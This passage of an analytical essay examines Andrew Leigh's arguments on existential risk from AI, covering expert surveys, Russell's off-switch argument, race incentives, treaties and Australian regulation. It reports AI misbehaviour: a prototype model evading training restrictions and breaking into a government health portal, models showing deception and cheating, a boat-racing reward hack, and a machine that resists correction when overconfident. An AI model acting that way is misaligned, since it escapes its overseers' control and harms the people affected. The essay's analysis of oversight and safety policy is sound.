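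The pandemic figure is no more certain. In his lecture, Leigh cites work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to support spending on biosecurity. Aird lists one of their estimates for biological war and terrorism as 0.00019 per cent a year, or about 1 in 5,000 a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than a hundred times higher.

Leigh's comparisons with everyday risks have a different problem because they mix time periods. In the book he compares the odds of catastrophe over a century with the reader's chance of dying from familiar causes in the next year, though a century gives disaster a hundred times as long to happen. He similarly told Carroll that one in six was about a 90-year-old's chance of dying within a year. Spread evenly, one in six per century is about 1 in 550 a year, which is less dramatic but still a little over half the yearly chance of a house fire.

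The risk from AI isn't spread evenly over the century, so an average doesn't show how much time people have to solve the problem. Ord said in 2020 that he didn't really think AI or engineered pandemics could cause an existential catastrophe the following year, though they well might within a hundred years. The yearly risk from AI should therefore have been far below 1 in 1,000 when Leigh was writing, and should rise as machines improve, until people either solve the problem or fail to.

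One could also object that the book gives whole chapters to nuclear war and climate change but none to "other environmental damage", such as biodiversity loss, though Ord assigns all three the same odds. Leigh told Carroll that discussing the probabilities might shift funding towards the most likely dangers, and by that standard his chapters are out of proportion. He could fairly answer that a nuclear war would be worth preventing even if everyone knew that humanity would recover.

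The definition of catastrophe matters more for the 2026 lecture. There Leigh defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, then cites Ord's one in six as the odds of it. But Ord's figure also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a future in which people survive under the control of machines. The chance of extinction alone must be lower, but we can't tell from Ord's total by how much. On the podcast, Leigh had used the broader definition, which fits Ord's figure.

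### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

The 2061 date that Leigh gave Carroll for machines overtaking people probably comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 45 years. Aird records that the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)".

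For the lecture, Leigh used the same team's newer and larger survey, published in 2025, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. This is also the more likely source of the 5 per cent he quoted on Hobart radio that day. The team asked three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent for AI advances in general, 5 per cent for AI advances within the next hundred years, and 10 per cent for people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, but the result suggests that the wording affects the numbers about as much as any settled opinion does.

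Leigh says that 41, 47 or 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability of more than 10 per cent. He must mean at least 10 per cent, since if 51 per cent of people had given more than 10 per cent, the median would have been above 10 per cent.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, said the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers were concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should cover the question. Van Erven's criticism is a good reason not to treat the 5 per cent figure as a measurement, but the figure is still evidence that many people who build these systems don't dismiss the danger.

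Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* seems to suggest the opposite. Only 3 per cent of the researchers in its survey were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. But the two surveys asked different questions, and both results could be right, because someone can think AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

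Experts also worry about catastrophes short of extinction. In a study that the University of Queensland (2026) reported in June, experts judged 5 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes, even with pragmatic mitigation over the next five years. Neil Thompson of MIT said the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate such risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower estimates. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting political and economic events, tried to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. Months of argument did little to close the gap. Both groups still considered AI the most likely cause of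 extinction, so the results support Leigh's ranking much better than his odds.

Since then, AI has advanced faster than either group expected. The median superforecaster predicted that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist predicted 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is some reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimate, but it bears only on the first half of Ord's calculation, whether people will build something smarter than themselves, and not on whether they would then lose control. If the first probability rose from 50 to 90 per cent and the second stayed at 20 per cent, Ord's estimate would rise from 10 to 18 per cent.

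Ord didn't make that change in 2024. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen, because of the war in Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race, and that the risk from climate change had fallen. He called the picture mixed for AI and pandemics, and said none of his estimates had changed much. He was encouraged that language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing. Governments had also begun to take the danger from AI seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

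### Researchers who reject the threat

The Conversation asked five researchers in Australia whether AI poses an existential threat. Three said no and two, including Shafiabady, said yes. Aaron Snoswell called current systems "stochastic parrots", which imitate intelligence by predicting patterns, and thought this approach was inherently limited. Simon Coghlan saw little evidence that a superintelligence was coming soon, because language models lack a reliable grasp of logic, facts and concepts. He worried that talk of superintelligence distracts from biased decisions, lost jobs and climate change, which he regarded as a genuine existential danger.

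Claims about what these systems can't do have tended to prove wrong. The systems now proving new theorems may still be predicting patterns, but they are evidently doing difficult intellectual work. Coghlan's point about distraction concerns where attention should go, so it would have force even if he were wrong about superintelligence.

Sarah Bentley, the third sceptic, argued that people write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat comes from humans. Snoswell agreed that the risks come from human choices. This point usefully corrects talk of AI as something that arrived from outer space, but it doesn't make the danger smaller, since people also build, fund and control nuclear weapons. Seyedali Mirjalili, who answered yes, was likewise more worried about people using AI to destroy civilisation than about AI doing so by itself. He thought the clearest route was militarisation, which could end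 in an AI-driven world war.

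## What Leigh proposes for AI safety

Leigh advises AI developers to make their systems observant, humble and altruistic. He takes these principles from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences (altruistic). It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are (humble), and it should learn about them from what people do (observant). Leigh told Information Age that this made more sense to him than trying to encode every human value. This approach also avoids the King Midas problem, because nobody has to write the goal down.

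### Why uncertainty helps

Humility matters most for the off switch. Suppose a machine could take an action that has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to people and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10. If it acts, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. But it can also propose the action and let a person decide. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and switch the machine off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The machine therefore does best by letting a person control the switch, even without a separate rule that requires it to obey.

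If the person errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 10*e*, which is less than 4 once *e* exceeds 0.3. More generally, if the machine puts the probability that the action is good at *p*, and *p* is at least a half, deferring beats acting only while *e* is below 1 − *p*. The machine therefore has less reason to accept correction as it learns and becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure, for example, it has no reason to consult someone who is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

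That is fine if the machine's confidence is justified. But suppose it is 99 per cent sure when it should be 70 per cent sure, and its overseer is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The machine will go ahead because it expects a value of 9.8 from doing so and 9.4 from deferring. The true expected values are 4 for going ahead and 6.5 for deferring.

In the Australian Treasury text of his 2026 lecture, Leigh supports what Johnson and colleagues call "wise AI", which would have intellectual humility, sensitivity to context, awareness of its own uncertainty and an ability to see other perspectives. He complains that current systems are often overconfident when they should reveal uncertainty, such as being only 70 per cent sure. The ability to see other perspectives also carries a risk, because a system that understands how people think is better at manipulating them.

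Neither proposal includes a method for building such a machine. Russell starts with a machine that already aims to satisfy human preferences and is unsure only what they are. Today's systems get their goals from training, which can instil the wrong one, as it did in the AI that hoarded keys. A system might also learn to sound humble because people reward it for doing so.

One reviewer of the book objected that the harder task is engineering the humans. A machine that learned from human behaviour would learn from plenty of cruelty and short-sightedness. Russell answers that a machine can work out what people want without copying what they do. That helps with the smoker who would rather quit, but not with people who want incompatible things or who want to hurt one another. The worked example has only one person at the switch, but with eight billion people, somebody has to decide whose preferences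 count. A machine that defers to whoever controls the switch will defer to a dictator if one controls it.

Leigh told Carroll that Russell's approach avoided locking in a particular moral code. By October 2026 he was more willing to say which values he wanted. In his National Press Club speech, Leigh noted that Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles their systems should follow, and that somebody has to choose between them when they conflict. He wanted AI that enlarges people's agency and encourages real connections with others, and he borrowed the language of love from an encyclical by Pope Leo. Many people would agree with him, but companies write these principles without giving voters a say.

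### Guardrails before the highway

Leigh's political slogan is that the guardrails should come before the highway. It may be too late to work out the ethical rules after someone has built a superintelligence. He rejected Elon Musk's idea of settling other planets as a backup for humanity, telling Carroll that it would cost far more than measures such as better coordination between AI teams.

In the book, Leigh finds that AI organisations' values statements commonly call for embedding human values, avoiding weapons that kill autonomously and encouraging collaboration over competition. Some also include Bostrom's common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Leigh takes this to mean that whoever develops superintelligence first should share it immediately rather than hold a 20-year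 patent on it.

Sharing the rewards would weaken the motive to race. Suppose two teams have an even chance of winning, and either can raise its chance to 60 per cent by cutting corners on safety, which adds danger equivalent to a loss of 5 for that team. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, cutting corners brings an expected gain of 10, which outweighs the added danger. If the winner keeps 60 and the loser gets 40, the expected gain falls to 2, less than the loss from the added danger.

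This works only if each team believes beforehand that the other will share, and Leigh offers an expectation rather than a guarantee. Also, giving everyone the superintelligence itself, rather than the wealth or medicines it produces, would give it to the terrorists Leigh worries about.

A ban on weapons that kill without a human decision would be easier to write than a rule requiring humility. But it wouldn't stop a superintelligence that did its damage through computer networks or by hiring people.

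Leigh's more ambitious idea is an enforceable treaty. Evans, who has spent decades on arms control, agreed that universal programming principles should eventually become a treaty. Compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium, but they can't yet look inside a model and confirm that it is altruistic. In the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cites in his lecture, only 20 per cent gave at least even odds that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a typical leading system's decisions. A treaty that limited computing power or required outside testing would be easier to enforce than one that required models to be altruistic.

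Leigh told Carroll that the Biological Weapons Convention had a smaller monitoring budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant, and that there was some evidence the Soviet Union hadn't fully shut down its weapons programs as the treaty required. An AI treaty with as little funding would be no better.

### From a climate-style panel to the Paris Call

Leigh also liked a 2018 proposal by Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Leigh told Carroll that the Trump administration didn't support the panel, partly because officials thought it would hold back the technology.

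Leigh's account is accurate but incomplete, because the Trump administration's position was less fixed than he suggested. The proposal became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States joined in 2020, while Trump was still president. Leigh could fairly reply that the US had joined only a mild version, since the partnership had no power to regulate anyone and spent much of its effort on matters such as data governance and the future of work.

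The International AI Safety Report now serves part of the purpose Leigh had in mind. Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, said in a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, that more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the latest edition. They found that leading models were showing early signs of deception and cheating.

So far, governments have only issued joint statements. In September 2026, Australia joined Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission in declaring that AI must remain under human control (Information Age, *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*, 2026). Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, also wanted the US and China to agree to a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Trump had said that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he had no interest in a cautious approach.

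On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the US nor China signed. Two weeks later, Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reported that António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework backed by independent oversight. This is close to what Leigh proposed in 2021, but the US and China, the two countries that matter most, haven't agreed to it.

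### Populists and polling days

Leigh thought an agreement on AI safety would probably be impossible if populists were in charge. His Lowy Institute article defines populism as the view that politics is a conflict between a pure mass of people and a vile elite. He counted five times as many populist leaders in office as in 1990.

In *Welcome to the Titanic*, Leigh's former university colleague Paul 't Hart (2021) quotes the book's argument that long-term threats call for strong science, effective institutions, global engagement and a sense of cooperation and order, and that populists are hostile to all of these. Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal fits this account, as does his remark about winning AI.

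But populism can't be the whole explanation. The Trump administration did join the 2020 partnership, and China, whose leaders never had to win an election by attacking an elite, also stayed out of the Paris Call. Even if a treaty would be easier to negotiate without populists in power, any government that thinks superintelligence would give its rival a decisive advantage would still have a reason to keep developing AI.

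Leigh's remedies for populism drew the sharpest criticism the book received. He recommends compulsory voting, weekend elections, independent bodies to draw electoral boundaries and better civics education, mostly with the United States in mind. 't Hart thought these sensible but far too small, and compared them to Al Gore's advice about light bulbs and thermostats after 200 pages on climate catastrophe.

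Evans made the more damaging point that Australia has had most of these reforms for decades. He wrote that they may have spared it the worst of populism, but that there was little sign they had produced the far-sighted government that existential risks require. He was more forgiving than 't Hart, though, because he knew from experience how hard it is to change priorities.

't Hart's example of a remedy on the right scale is the political scientist Yehezkel Dror's proposal for a global directorate of expert rulers with enough military power to enforce its decisions. 't Hart calls this deeply controversial. It also looks a lot like the permanent worldwide tyranny that Leigh counts among the catastrophes, an existential risk that modest reforms don't create.

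In his Lowy Institute article, Leigh also calls for well-paid jobs in places hit by technological change and for education open to everyone. These measures address the causes of populism more directly than voting rules do. He also recommends the Stoic virtues of courage, prudence, justice and moderation, but admitted to Carroll that he had no good strategy for spreading them.

Speed is a bigger problem than size. Leigh complained that Americans had stopped updating their constitution two generations ago. In October 2026 he said that at the current pace, the AI systems of 2030 would be 100 times as capable as today's. He seems to have extrapolated from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which doubles about every seven months and at that rate would grow by a factor of nearly 100 in just under four years. But an agent that can handle a task 100 times as long isn't necessarily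 100 times as capable. Even so, nobody is likely to fix American democracy by 2030.

### Rifles and gun safes

Populism is missing from the reasons Leigh gives in his lecture for why societies spend too little on survival. He relies on incentives, which affect well-meaning governments too. If *π* is the probability of extinction and *M* is the effort people put into reducing it, then

$$\frac{d\pi}{dM} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial A}\frac{\partial A}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial D}\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}$$

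The first term is the effect on risk of holding back dangerous capability, *A*, and the second is the effect of building up defensive capacity, *D*. Both are negative, so either kind of effort lowers the risk. In AI, *A* includes more powerful and autonomous models, better hacking and faster AI-assisted research. *D* includes alignment research, testing, monitoring and institutions willing to slow down when there are warning signs.

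Suppose a safety program costs $1 billion and brings the world $10 billion in benefits. A country that receives 2 per cent of the benefits gets $200 million, so it won't pay for the program alone. If 50 such countries reason this way, nobody pays and everyone is worse off. A country that receives a quarter of the benefits gets $2.5 billion, so it should pay even if nobody else does. Free-riding therefore explains Australia's behaviour better than America's, especially as Jones's calculations would justify large spending even on selfish grounds.

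Leigh has other explanations that apply to big countries. Governments may underestimate the danger because they have no long record to go on. A government that improves AI oversight may succeed by preventing anything dramatic, which is hard to boast about at an election. Voters also have little reason to study the problem, because one vote makes almost no difference to it.

Companies favour *A* over *D* because it is more profitable, and Leigh says we are often better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe. He worries about *A* growing much faster than *D*. If the risk depends on the ratio of *A* to *D*, and *A* doubles every year while *D* grows by half every year, the ratio will be about four times as high after five years.

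However, nobody knows how to measure either stock, and some work adds to both. Leigh makes this point about biology, where better modelling can improve both vaccines and pathogens. The same is true of AI, where research into how models work could help engineers find a hidden goal but also build a stronger model. Paying for "safety" therefore won't necessarily let *D* catch up.

### Slowing the loop

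Leigh would therefore also restrain *A* directly, by slowing or more closely examining recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design better AI. He thinks these measures could be worth a modest delay in progress, but doesn't say who would impose them or how.

Anthropic has since tried a small version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait is an experiment and binds only Anthropic. Its researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one during those two weeks.

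A fixed wait would matter more if progress sped up. Two weeks is about 15 per cent of the cycle if a new model arrives every three months, and nearly half if one arrives every month. The hypothetical machine whose first redesign takes a year, and each later one half as long as the one before, would complete a hundred redesigns in two years. A 14-day wait after each would extend that to almost six.

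A wait between redesigns would give outsiders the time Leigh wants them to have to check what was happening. But a single redesign could still be a large jump, and a company that waits alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. The wait is also useful only if somebody tests the new model in that time and can stop the research if the results are bad.

### What Australia can do

Leigh said in his lecture that a country of Australia's size would have more influence if it specialised, perhaps in cyber, biosecurity, autonomy or evaluation. The government has started on evaluation. Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, gave the new institute the job of assessing emerging AI capabilities and sharing what it learns. Charlton said the institute began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In May 2026 it gained access to British and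 Canadian testing methods. It is also supporting work by CSIRO, the national science agency, on how people can oversee very capable systems, and working with the Gradient Institute to study what can go wrong when many AI agents interact.

In arguing for testing, Charlton gave the example of an AI that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It earned points for hitting targets, so it drove in circles around a lagoon, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. He said that people whose job is to probe these systems were catching such failures before they reached the real world.

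In June, the month before Leigh's speech, a prototype OpenAI model had already got around its restrictions during training and broken into a private section of an Australian government health statistics portal. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff check once a day. An institute that tests finished models can't catch a failure during training if the company doesn't report it.

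The breach made Australia's earlier policy look too relaxed. In May, when Leigh gave his lecture, de Silva reported in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* that the government had dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails and would rely on existing laws. Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who had argued for light regulation, which is awkward because he also wanted safeguards to come before the technology. He could answer that ordinary uses of AI need only light regulation while the most powerful models need much more, but in the lecture he set out priorities and didn't propose a law.

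The government changed course in July. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, describes a party in which some wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions and others wanted to "put the whole thing in a box". Albanese promised both investment and regulation. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced national AI standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation was due in early 2027. The plans it described mostly concerned data centres' energy use and payment for Australian artists rather than extinction.

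On 10 November, after the breach, Albanese announced a safety regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies' main duties would be to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. Companies that didn't comply would face significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to carry out risk assessments.

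These rules would build up *D*, and compulsory reporting would directly address OpenAI's three-month silence. Parliament still has to pass them. None of the announced duties limits the use of AI to improve AI, and most of that research happens overseas. Australia can make safety a condition of doing business there, but a company could give up the Australian market rather than comply.

Leigh isn't in charge of any of this. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues assign him to examine consumer law, including "surveillance pricing", in which shops use personal data to set prices, and AI agents that buy things for people. These agents raise a small version of the alignment problem, since they might serve the seller better than the buyer.

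His competition portfolio gives him a more direct interest in AI companies. In a 2023 interview with Miah Hammond-Errey of the United States Studies Centre, he worried that AI might end up like internet search, with one dominant provider. He said newcomers struggle to get expensive chips and private data, and non-compete clauses stop them from hiring experienced staff. He added that the market leader learns from its users, and that companies can attract people with a free product and start charging later.

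More competition would help prevent the monopoly on power that Leigh fears, but it could also put more companies in the AI race. Competition law also normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, as they would in a joint slowdown. However, Australia's competition regulator can authorise such agreements if the public benefit outweighs the harm.
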